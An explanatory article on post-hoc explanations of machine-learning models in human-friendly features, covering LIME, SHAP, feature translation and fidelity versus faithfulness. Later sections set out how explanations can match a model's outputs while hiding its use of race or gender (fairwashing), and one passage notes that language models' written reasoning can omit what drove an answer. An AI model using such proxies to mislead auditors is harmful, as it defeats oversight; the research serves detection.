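# Explaining a model in features it does not use: easier understanding and the risk of misleading approximation

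## What it means to explain a model in features it does not use

Many machine-learning models compute with features that mean nothing to the people who rely on them, so explanations of these models often use different features. For example, an explanation might refer to regions of a picture when the image classifier takes in pixels, or to a neighbourhood when the house-price model takes in map coordinates. This makes the explanation easier to follow, but it also means the explanation can be clear and convincing yet wrong about the model. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2016 about how serious this problem is.

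In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a random forest of 1,000 decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative. A method called word2vec replaces each word of a review with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and the forest takes the average of those vectors as its input. Each tree branches on whether some coordinate of the average lies above or below a threshold. These coordinates would not help someone understand why a review was classified as negative, so the explanation uses words, even though the forest does not take them as input. It lists up to ten words from the review, each with a weight for or against the predicted label.

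The coordinates are the *model features*, the inputs or internal quantities that the model computes with. The words are the *explanation features*, the human-friendly features used in the explanation, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. A *mapping* translates between the two. Here the mapping uses word2vec, and deleting "dull" from the review and recomputing the average gives the forest a new input. The word list is a *post-hoc explanation*, one produced after training for a model that wasn't built to be readable. It comes from a *surrogate*, a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated model's outputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits its surrogate to the model's outputs on many altered copies of a single input.

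### Fidelity and faithfulness

*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) writes it as 1 − L(E, B), where E is the explanation, B is the black-box model, and L is the average disagreement between them over the data. If every mismatch counts as one error, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer.

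*Faithfulness* is a harder standard that concerns whether the explanation identifies what drives the model's outputs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an interpretation reflects "the true reasoning process of the model" and separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can be misleading even when its outputs match the model's perfectly.

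The field's terms can mislead here, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that nobody has standardised them. When Ribeiro and colleagues call a LIME explanation "locally faithful", they mean that it corresponds to how the model behaves near the input, which is fidelity. Elsewhere in the same paper they test something closer to faithfulness proper. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, then checked how many of those words the explanations recovered. LIME found more than 90 per cent. They could run this check only because those classifiers took words as inputs, so the model and the explanation had the same features. The forest on averaged vectors does not take words as inputs, so there is no list of the words it used to compare with an explanation.

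Recent papers still distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether the explanation helps users reach their goals) as separate qualities, and still lists LIME among the standard ways of highlighting the words that mattered. *State over Tokens* (2025) applies the distinction to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, which can lay out a valid path to the solution yet omit factors that affected the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies it to verbalisers, language models that turn another model's activations (the numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes an input) into sentences. For example, a verbaliser might describe a model as deciding to soften bad news, which is highly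 plausible but could still be unfaithful.

### Why explanations leave the model's own features behind

In the founding statement of the approach, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation needs a representation that people understand, "regardless of the actual features used by the model". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave the reason in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. The best systems for images, sound and text use features that no one can read, and a simple model built on those features is also unreadable. If the explanation can use its own features, engineers are free to choose whatever model works best. The same paper concedes that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation.

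The problem extends beyond pixels and vectors. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue from work in five professional fields that models are "only as interpretable as their features", and that this holds for plain regression too. One of their cases is a linear model for screening reports of child abuse. People had chosen its more than 400 features by hand and worded them in English, but the screeners still had trouble with entries such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

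For ordinary tables of data, translating an explanation into readable features can look almost trivial. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an estate agent who consults a model of Californian house prices. The default explanation shows separate bars for latitude and longitude, a value of 1.00 for a column about nearness to the bay, and a median income of 1.23. The translated explanation gives the block's location as San Bruno, near the bay, and its median income as $34,231.

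Turning a rescaled value such as 1.23 back into dollars loses no information. Replacing latitude and longitude with a neighbourhood does, because every block in San Bruno then has the same label while the model still computes with exact positions. Words and image regions also lose information, and they are even further from the features the model uses. Nobody could work out from a list of ten words which coordinates the forest branched on.

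### Choosing a vocabulary

If an explanation need not use the model's own features, someone has to choose which features it uses. In *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* (March 2018), Weld and Bansal treat this as a general problem, the choice of an "explanatory vocabulary". Their main example is LIME's handling of photographs. Single pixels are too low-level to mean anything to a person. The network's hidden layers detect useful patterns, but nobody knows what most of those patterns denote, which is why the network is hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used an off-the-shelf segmentation program to divide a picture into patches of similar pixels, and used the patches as explanation features.

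Weld and Bansal call this pragmatic. The patches are easy to display and carry some meaning, but the program draws them without regard to how the classifier decides. It puts a boundary where the colour changes, whether or not the classifier responds to anything inside the patch. When a classifier's internals can't be inspected, Weld and Bansal think that there is probably no better option and that any explanation will lack faithfulness.

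An engineer with access to the model has better choices. One is to train a classifier together with a captioning system, so that the hidden layers may come to match properties people can name. One such system justified the label "Laysan Albatross" by citing a hooked yellow beak, a white neck and a black back, though systems of this kind sometimes mention details that are not in the picture. Another is to search a finished network for units that respond to known objects, parts and textures. The revised version of the article, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), adds that users who correct an explanation will want the correction to change the model, but the mapping from the model's features to the explanation's features cannot in general be inverted.

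Both versions of the article suggest that explanations may need new terms for what existing words do not cover. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) makes this its central argument. It starts from the premise, acknowledged as such, that humans and machines divide up the world differently. There is some support for this premise, since researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. The paper's most useful example is a single unit in a language model that tracked the positive or negative tone of sentences fairly well, which its discoverers named the "sentiment neuron". The name makes it easy to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment, and a new word would remind readers that it probably does not.

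One objection is that a longer description in ordinary words would do the same job. Hewitt and colleagues grant that it might, but reply that paragraph-long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. Their concession implies that the danger lies in short, familiar words, which readers of explanations like best.

### Lipton's warning

In the year LIME appeared, Lipton (2016) cautioned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* against post-hoc explanations "optimized to placate subjective demands". Someone who tunes a method until people are satisfied may end up, "deliberately or not", with explanations that are plausible but misleading. Lipton compares this to employers and colleges attributing their decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality. Journalists and social scientists have shown that these easily understood reasons often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

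Weld and Bansal cite psychological findings that give this warning some support. People prefer an explanation with one clause to one with two, even when the longer one is more probable, and merely offering an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely. A developer who picks the explanations that users rate highest will therefore tend to pick short ones, and will raise users' confidence in the model whether or not that confidence is justified. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) distinguishes "descriptive" strategies, which aim for the greatest fidelity that a given form of explanation allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some fidelity to be convincing.

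A *misleading* explanation leads its reader to a wrong judgement of the model, whether or not anyone meant it to. A *deceptive* explanation is a misleading one that somebody chose or designed for that effect. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) calls it unethical to raise trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand, and worse to optimise the description to hide undesirable attributes. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with a plausible account of it. The judge will take that account for the model's reasoning, and they suggest that this may be the worst case of all if the account is unfaithful.

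### Three sources of error

An explanation in features the model does not use can go wrong because the surrogate model is too simple, the mapping between the two sets of features loses information, or a feature in the explanation is only a proxy for what the model uses. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

A surrogate is too simple when it cannot express how the explanation features interact. Ribeiro and colleagues explain why a neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. Their linear surrogate, which can only add up separate weights, gives positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination produced the result. In a simplified version, suppose a model outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Over the four possible combinations, counted equally, the best linear fit gives each word a weight of 0.5, with a constant of −0.25.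 It predicts 0.25 for a sentence that keeps only "bad", where the model gives 0, and 0.75 for the full sentence, where the model gives 1. A developer can measure and report this disagreement, and making "not bad" a single explanation feature would remove it.

The mapping loses information when the explanation features cannot express what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image regions can explain that label, because it depends on the tone of the whole picture. Mapping back to a picture can also introduce errors, because the method has to show the model a picture with some region "absent". Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83 per cent probability and hid every region but one.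 The probability fell only to 77 per cent when they painted each hidden region in its own average colour, as LIME does, but to 9 per cent when they painted the regions black. The average colours had left enough of the outlines for the classifier to use, so the regions were not really absent. A surrogate can fit the model's outputs on such pictures closely, and score well on fidelity, while its weights badly understate what the hidden regions contribute.

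A *proxy feature* is one that correlates with another closely enough to stand in for it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most use age and criminal history but not race, which correlates with both in the available data. An explanation that attributes a predicted arrest to the person being black could therefore match the model's predictions fairly well and still be false about what the model computes. Proxies can also replace features the model does use, as when Lakkaraju and Bastani built explanations that leave out race and gender for a model that uses both. Fidelity gives little protection against such errors, because an explanation that uses a good proxy can agree with the model's outputs.

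Researchers disagree about how much error is tolerable. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched its model completely would be the model, so every post-hoc explanation is wrong somewhere. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read directly, and that post-hoc explanations should be called something more modest, such as "summaries of predictions". Jacovi and Goldberg agree that approximation loses information, but they call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and argue that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. They add that a supposedly readable model deserves the same scrutiny.

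An argument of this kind needs evidence about readers as well as models. The evidence should show whether people understand a model better when the explanation uses more familiar features, and whether the explanation leads them to trust a model they should not. An explanation can help people decide when to trust a model without helping them understand it, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the model when the explanation looks sensible, and their decisions would improve without their learning anything about how the model works.

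## How an explanation in human-friendly features is computed

There are two common ways to compute an explanation in features the model does not use. LIME fits a surrogate model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. For tabular data, developers often calculate how much each column the model uses contributed to the output, then translate those contributions into more readable features.

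### LIME step by step

Take the photograph of the Eskimo dog again. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, use it to illustrate LIME's procedure, which has six steps.

1. Divide the input into parts. The input, x, is a long list of pixel values. A segmentation program divides the photograph into 11 regions, and LIME represents it as x′, a list of 11 ones, where each 1 means that a region is present.
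2. Switch parts off at random. Changing some of the ones to zeros gives a variant, z′, and LIME generates many of these.
3. Map each variant back to a real input. The classifier only accepts pictures, so LIME builds a picture, z, that keeps the original pixels in every region marked 1 and covers every region marked 0 with a plain colour.
4. Query the model. The classifier gives each altered picture a probability of showing an Eskimo dog, f(z).
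5. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, so that pictures with few hidden regions count for more.
6. Fit the surrogate, g. This is a linear model that predicts f(z) from the ones and zeros in z′. Its weights are the explanation, and a large positive weight means that the probability tended to be higher when that region was visible.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the aim of the procedure as a formula:

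ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here ξ(x) is the explanation of the input x, f is the model, and G is the set of surrogates the developer considers, such as all linear models. "Argmin" means the surrogate g that makes the total in brackets smallest. To compute the weighted squared error L, LIME squares the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's output for each variant, multiplies it by the closeness weight πₓ(z), and adds up the results. A small L means high fidelity near the input. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which stops the surrogate from giving a weight to every word of a long review.

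Ribeiro and colleagues make this penalty a strict limit: Ω is zero if at most K features have nonzero weights and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. The image versions described in *LIMEtree* and *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) instead use a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so it shrinks all of them but removes none.

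Computing an explanation takes many queries to the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants of the input to explain one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network from Google, took about ten minutes.

Each surrogate also explains only one label. Inception's top three labels for one picture were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21), and LIME produced a separate set of highlighted regions for each. The guitar was acoustic, but the regions for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which made the mistake look reasonable. Sokol and Flach object that users have to compare these separate explanations for themselves. Their alternative, LIMEtree, fits a single decision tree to several labels.

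The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original, and the width σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. The weights can depend heavily on how the developer measures distance. Tan and colleagues analyse a version in which D² is the number of hidden regions and σ is 0.25, the default for images. If a picture has 20 regions, a variant with one region hidden has a weight of about one ten-millionth, and a variant with half of them hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two in 100,000 random variants have fewer than two hidden regions. Nearly all the queries therefore have almost no influence on the surrogate, and the ridge penalty pulls its weights towards zero.

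The explanation then depends on which variants happened to be generated. On one image, two runs with 16,384 variants each gave explanations that overlapped by less than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. To fix this, Tan and colleagues generate mostly variants that are close to the original, which approaches the same answer with far fewer queries. Sokol and Flach instead use the cosine distance, which depends on the share of regions still visible. At the same width of 0.25, their formula gives a half-hidden picture a weight of about 0.5.

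### Features that act together

When two words interact, as in "not bad", a linear surrogate can leave one of them out. Suppose a film review contains this phrase and a model gives it a positive score of 0.8. LIME tests all four combinations of the two words, weighted equally here for simplicity.

| Words kept | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "not" only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
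| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With equal weights, the surrogate's weight for a word is the average score with the word minus the average score without it. For "not" this is 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, and for "bad" it is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. The surrogate's constant is 0.3, which is its score when both words are removed. The explanation would list "not" as a positive word and leave "bad" out.

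Deleting "bad" from the full phrase lowers the model's score from 0.8 to 0.4. Deleting "bad" when "not" is already gone raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5. These changes of −0.4 and +0.4 average to zero, so "bad" gets a weight of zero even though deleting it changes the score in both cases.

A developer who checked the surrogate's fit would see that it was poor. The usual measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. The surrogate misses every score by 0.2, so its squared errors add up to 0.16. The squared differences between the model's scores and their average add up to 0.25, so R-squared is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of this kind with the explanation.

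Weighting the variants by closeness changes the word weights. If each deleted word halves a variant's weight, "not" gets about +0.43 and "bad" about +0.13. As the width shrinks further, the word weights approach +0.7 and +0.4, which are the effects of deleting each word from the full phrase. So for the same model and the same review, the weight of "bad" can range from 0 to +0.4 depending on the width, which the reader of the explanation may never see.

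The developer could instead treat "not bad" as one feature. Only two variants remain, the review with the phrase (0.8) and without it (0.5), so the phrase gets a weight of +0.3. The fit is perfect because a line can always pass through two points. This explanation is true and easy to understand, but it no longer includes how the model treats either word alone.

The surrogate can also include both words and the phrase as three separate features. It then reproduces all four scores with a constant of 0.5 and weights of −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and +0.8 for the phrase. This is the most accurate of these explanations, but readers have to add the three weights to see that the phrase raised the score.

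Neighbouring regions of a picture can interact in a similar way. In the dog photograph, the two most important regions are next to each other and have weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. When Sokol and Flach left only the first visible, the probability fell only to 77 per cent. Uncovering the second as well raised it only to 81 per cent, although its weight suggests a rise of about 30 points.

### What "absent" means for text, images and tables

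LIME's weights measure what happens when a feature is absent, so they depend on how the mapping removes it. Text is the easiest case because a text classifier accepts a shorter text, so a word can simply be deleted. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME's usual mapping, in which switching a word off sets its count to zero. If a review uses "good" three times, all three disappear together. Sokol and Flach point out that a developer can also use word stems as features, or groups of neighbouring words, which would keep "not bad" together.

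An image classifier does not accept a picture with a hole in it, so LIME has to fill the hidden regions. Tan and colleagues write the mapping as z = x ⊙ z′ + r ⊙ (1 − z′), where ⊙ multiplies item by item and r holds the replacement for each region. Common replacements are black, a blurred copy of the region and the region's average colour. Filling each region with its average colour can leave outlines visible. Using a single colour for the whole picture leaves no outlines between hidden regions, but it assumes the classifier does not associate that colour with any of its labels.

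In the text and image mappings, each list of ones and zeros corresponds to exactly one shortened text or altered picture, once the developer has fixed the replacement colour for pictures. To convert a list back into a text or picture, LIME only has to store the original word order or pixels.

Tables are harder because a column of numbers has no parts to delete. A feature such as "exactly 70 g of sugar per 100 g" is of little use, because 0 g and 100 g would both count as its absence. LIME therefore groups the values in each numerical column into bins, and the explanation feature is "the value is in the same bin as the value being explained".

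*bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two columns, in which the row to explain has the values 4 and 2. The first column is divided into bins of below 2, from 2 to 7, and above 7, and the second into bins of below 0, and 0 or more. The explanation features are therefore "the first value is between 2 and 7" and "the second value is at least 0", and both are true of this row. The weight of the first feature shows only whether a value between 2 and 7 raises the model's output compared with a value outside that range.

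To switch this feature off, LIME has to give the model a number. It picks another bin at random, then draws a number from a bell curve fitted to the training data in that bin. Two variants with the same list of ones and zeros might therefore contain different numbers, such as 1.5 and 9. The text and image mappings do not have this randomness.

The table mapping also discards information twice. Binning treats all values between 2 and 7 as the same, and converting the bins to ones and zeros then treats values below 2 the same as values above 7. If the model gives high scores below 2, low scores above 7 and middling scores in between, the effects of leaving the middle bin can cancel out, giving the column a weight near zero even though the model relies on it.

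For tables, Sokol and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the steps. The developer generates rows of real numbers close to the one being explained, queries the model on them, and only then sorts them into bins. This avoids having to turn a bin back into a number, but the method now depends on generating rows that are close enough. Sokol and Flach also recommend drawing the bins with a decision tree fitted to the model's outputs, since the choice of bins can change the explanation. This puts the edges where the model's output changes, whereas standard bins divide the data into groups of equal size.

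Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them make assumptions. They want researchers who publish a feature ranking to state what it meant for a feature to be "absent", what they compared the input with and how they sampled its neighbourhood. The "not bad" example supports this recommendation, since "bad" had several defensible weights and a reader could not interpret any of them without knowing the settings.

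### Contributions that add up to the prediction

For tables, a developer can often calculate contributions for the model's input columns and then translate them into readable features, without needing a surrogate on those features. This works when people can derive the readable features from the model's columns, as they can derive a neighbourhood from latitude and longitude. It would not work for the random forest on averaged word vectors, because no group of coordinates corresponds to a word.

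The contributions are usually Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. Lundberg and Lee's version for models, SHAP, starts from a base value, φ₀, which is the model's expected output before any features of the input are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. Since the size of a change can depend on the order, the contribution of feature i, written φᵢ, is its average change over all possible orders. The contributions and the base value add up to the prediction:

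φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x)

In the film review, the base value is 0.5, the score with neither word. Adding "not" changes the score by −0.1 if it is added first and by +0.7 if it is added after "bad", so its average contribution is +0.3. Adding "bad" changes the score by −0.4 if it is added first and by +0.4 if it is added after "not", so its average contribution is 0. The total is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8, which is exactly the model's score, whereas the linear surrogate gave 0.6. However, the contributions still don't show that the two words interact, and "bad" still appears not to matter.

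All the contributions are in the units of the model's output, and they add up to the difference between the base value and the prediction, so a developer can combine some of them without changing the total. For example, if latitude lowers a predicted house price by $10,000 and longitude raises it by $25,000, the explanation can show one bar for location at +$15,000.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the developer drops the complexity penalty and uses a particular set of closeness weights. They proved that, for a given set of explanation features and a given way of removing them, only one set of contributions has three reasonable properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the input has a contribution of zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature has a larger effect.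 Their result does not determine which features a developer should use.

Shapley values also need a definition of "absent". A developer can fill the hidden columns with values from other rows regardless of the visible columns, or only with values that are likely given the visible columns. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices generally give different contributions unless the columns are independent.

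### Translating contributions into readable features

Pyreal, the software that Zytek and colleagues wrote for this purpose, handles up to four versions of a feature. For example, a block of houses may enter the system with latitude 37.7 and longitude −122.5. The model might receive this location in one-hot encoding, as a set of true/false columns, one for each neighbourhood, with "Oceanview" set to true. The explanation method receives a single "neighbourhood" column, and the reader sees "Oceanview (San Francisco)". The explanation method needs its own version because some methods shuffle the values in each column, and shuffling the true/false columns separately could put a block in two neighbourhoods or in none.

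After calculating the contributions, Pyreal works backwards through the transforms. It adds up the contributions of one-hot columns to get a single number for the category. It leaves the contribution of a rescaled column unchanged and converts only the displayed value. A column that the developer left out of the model gets a contribution of zero. Some transforms merge several columns in a way that no rule can undo for contributions. In those cases, Pyreal stops translating or skips that step.

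In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek and colleagues list transforms that make features easier to read and illustrate them with data on forest cover. Each row describes a 30-by-30-metre patch of Roosevelt National Forest, and the task is to predict its forest type. The table below follows one patch and adds what a developer would do with the contributions.

| Transform | Example | Contribution | Can the reader recover the model's values? |
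|---|---|---|---|
| Undo scaling | Elevation of 0.784 becomes 3,179 m | Unchanged | Yes |
| Undo one-hot encoding | Four true/false columns become "wilderness area: Comanche Peak" | Add the four | Yes |
| Bin by meaning | 3,179 m becomes "subalpine" | Unchanged | No |
| Combine measurements | 450 m horizontally and 56 m vertically from water become 453 m | Add the two | No |
| Use a broader category | The soil type becomes one of eight geologic zones | Unchanged | No |
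| Build an abstract concept | Three readings of sunlight become "light level: high" | Add the three | No |

Undoing the scaling loses nothing because the developer has kept the constants. Multiplying 0.784 by the standard deviation of about 280 m and adding the mean of about 2,960 m gives back 3,179 m. Undoing one-hot encoding is also exact, because "Comanche Peak" means that its own column is true and the other three are false. Squaring a column of square roots also recovers the original values, as long as those were not negative.

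Binning by meaning replaces a number with a term that people in the field already use. Zytek and colleagues contrast Colorado's ecological zones, such as foothills and subalpine, with equal-width bins, such as "2,525 m to 3,192 m". Both schemes lose information, since each puts patches at 3,179 m and 3,123 m in the same category, but "subalpine" means more to an ecologist.

The label loses information, but the contribution is still the one calculated for 3,179 m. The explanation is therefore accurate if a reader takes it to mean "this patch's elevation, which is in the subalpine zone, raised the score by this much". Another subalpine patch could have a quite different contribution, so the reader would be wrong to conclude that subalpine land in general raises the score by that amount.

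Abstract concepts can hide more information. The light level combines readings of how brightly the sun lights the patch at 9 a.m., noon and 3 p.m. on the summer solstice. One patch has readings of 156, 231 and 211, and another has 228, 229 and 187. Both have a "high" light level, but the first is brighter in the afternoon and the second in the morning. If the model relies mainly on the morning reading, an explanation that cites a high light level describes both patches correctly but hides the difference the model uses. Zytek and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use a broad category to hide such a difference.

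Some features need more context because the original data can't be recovered from them. A patient's pulse recording can't be reconstructed from its average, for example, so Zytek and colleagues suggest showing the recording next to the feature's contribution. They also recommend marking any value that a program filled in because the measurement was missing. Otherwise, a reader would mistake a filled-in elevation for a measured one.

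### When adding contributions changes the answer

Adding contributions always preserves the total, but the sum for a group can differ from what the group would have received as a single feature. Suppose a model adds $60,000 to the price of a house only if the house has a pool, a terrace and a sea view, and the comparison house has none of them. The three features are equally necessary, so each gets $20,000. Adding the contributions of the pool and the terrace gives "outdoor space" $40,000. If the developer instead treats outdoor space as one feature, there are two equally necessary features and each gets $30,000, so the sea view's contribution rises by half even though the house and the model are the same.

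Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved in *groupShapley* that the two calculations agree if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the columns in different groups are statistically independent. The house example breaks the first condition, and real data often break the second because columns are usually dependent in most applied fields.

Jullum and colleagues recommend calculating contributions for the groups directly, which is also much faster. The number of combinations to consider doubles with every extra feature, so putting 50 columns into five groups cuts that number by a factor of more than ten trillion. But the developer must choose the groups before the calculation, whereas anyone can add up existing contributions from individual features into new groups.

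The same problem affects one-hot columns, whose contributions are normally added up to give the contribution of the categorical feature. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, show that this sum does not, in general, equal the feature's own contribution. They tested a simulated model with one three-valued categorical feature and three numerical columns. For one row, the sum changed sign depending on whether the feature was encoded in three true/false columns or two, although both encodings carry the same information. The sum also often had the opposite sign from the feature's own contribution. The errors were large for almost all of 1,000 further rows.

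Amoukou and colleagues therefore recommend treating the encoded columns as one feature throughout the calculation, which recovers the category's own contribution exactly. But their results support the rule for rescaled columns, because they proved that a smooth, reversible change of units does not change Shapley values as long as the model still gives the same outputs.

There is no single correct way to form the groups. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping columns either by what they describe or by how strongly they depend on one another. For house prices, groups based on meaning might include the building, luxury amenities, the location and the surroundings. Groups based on dependence would put strongly dependent columns together, even if people think of them as different things. Otherwise, Shapley values split the effect of these columns into many small pieces that are easy to overlook.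 Jullum and colleagues suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings, which would also show how much the ranking depends on the choice of groups.

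## Formal results: matching a model's outputs with the wrong features

The choice of groups can change how important a feature looks. More seriously, an explanation can match the model's outputs while replacing the feature the model relies on with a different one. Lakkaraju and Bastani worked out formally when this can happen.

### Defining a misleading explanation

In their setting, a person sees an explanation E and then decides whether to trust a black-box model B. O(E) is 1 if the person trusts the model and 0 if not, and O*(B) is 1 if the model deserves trust. The explanation is misleading when O(E) and O*(B) differ, whether it leads people to distrust a sound model or to trust a bad one. In practice, a model "deserves trust" if people who can read the model itself would trust it, so the standard is still a human judgement.

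To prove their results, Lakkaraju and Bastani need a rule that predicts these judgements, so they assume that people look mainly at which features appear. *Desired* features are those people expect to see, such as a defendant's previous failures to appear in court. *Prohibited* features are those people expect not to see, such as race. *Neutral* features, which the paper calls "ambivalent", are those people don't mind either way. An explanation or a model is *acceptable* if it includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones.

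The rule predicts that people will trust the model if the explanation is acceptable and its error L(E, B), the shortfall from perfect fidelity, is at most a tolerated level ε₊. The model deserves trust if the model itself is acceptable. The explanation is "potentially misleading" when the rule's prediction differs from what the model deserves. Both theorems below are about potentially misleading explanations, because only an experiment can show whether people judge models this way. Lakkaraju and Bastani ran such an experiment with law students.

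### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

Theorem 3.1 states that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. The proof is an example with a desired feature, x₁, and a prohibited feature, x₂. The values of x₁ follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model and the explanation are:

B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

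E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Because x₁ = x₂ in every case, the two rules always give the same output, so L(E, B) = 0 and fidelity is 1. The model uses the prohibited feature, so it isn't acceptable. The explanation uses only the desired feature and has no error, so people accept it however little error they tolerate. The predicted verdicts differ, which completes the proof.

As long as the two features stay equal, a model that used x₁ would have treated everyone identically. But someone who improves x₁ because it appears in the explanation will find that the decision does not change, and the explanation will fail in any population where the features differ. Where law or ethics forbids using x₂ regardless of the outcome, identical treatment does not make the explanation harmless.

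### Imperfect proxies

Real features rarely match exactly, so suppose that x₁ and x₂ are both standard normal with correlation r. Then x₂ = r·x₁ + √(1 − r²)·z, where z is another standard normal variable, independent of x₁. Plot each case as a point with coordinates x₁ and z, and the points spread evenly in every direction around the origin. The explanation's output changes at the line x₁ = 0, and the model's output changes at the line x₂ = 0. These lines cross at an angle of arccos(r), so the rules disagree in two opposite wedges of that angle. The wedges cover arccos(r)/π of all directions, which gives:

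Probability that the rules agree = 1 − arccos(r)/π

| Correlation r | Fidelity on ordinary data | Average number of cases per disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 66.7% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 85.6% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 89.9% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 95.5% | 22 |
| 1.00 | 100% | No disagreements |

If the true rule is available for comparison, its fidelity is 100 per cent, which is higher than the proxy's whenever r is below 1. But a simple surrogate for a complicated model will usually make some errors even when it uses the right features, so someone who sees only a fidelity of 95.5 per cent can't tell whether the missing 4.5 points come from simplification or from a wrong feature.

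The average also doesn't show who the errors affect. The explanation predicts the wrong output exactly when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. At r = 0.95, where fidelity is about 90 per cent, all the errors therefore fall on the roughly one person in ten whose features don't fit the usual pattern. One way to look for such errors is to compare fidelity across subgroups. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists this among the checks for *fairwashing*, the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair, but notes that any imperfect surrogate will show some differences.

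Small disagreements between a surrogate and its model can also reduce predictive accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched their network closely but lost the accuracy that set the network apart from simpler models. In several cases, they predicted real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

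### When a misleading explanation must exist

Theorem 3.2 gives a general condition. Suppose the model B is not acceptable. A potentially misleading explanation, E₊, exists if:

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

- L(E, B) is the error of the best simple explanation that may use any feature. It is small if a simple rule can summarise the model well.
- ε_R, the restriction error, is the disagreement between B and B₊, the acceptable model that imitates B most closely. B₊ can be as complicated as necessary. The restriction error is small if the other features contain enough information to reconstruct the prohibited ones.
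- ε_A is the extra error from using only acceptable explanations of B₊. It equals L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊), where E₊ is the best acceptable explanation of B₊ and E′ is the best explanation of any kind. (The paper prints this subtraction in the opposite order, but the proof needs this one.) It should be close to zero, because B₊ does not use the prohibited features anyway.
- ε₊ is the error that people tolerate.

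The proof relies on disagreement behaving like distance: the disagreement between two rules is never more than the sum of their disagreements with a third. Therefore:

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E₊, B₊) + ε_R

= L(E′, B₊) + ε_A + ε_R

≤ L(E, B₊) + ε_A + ε_R

≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A
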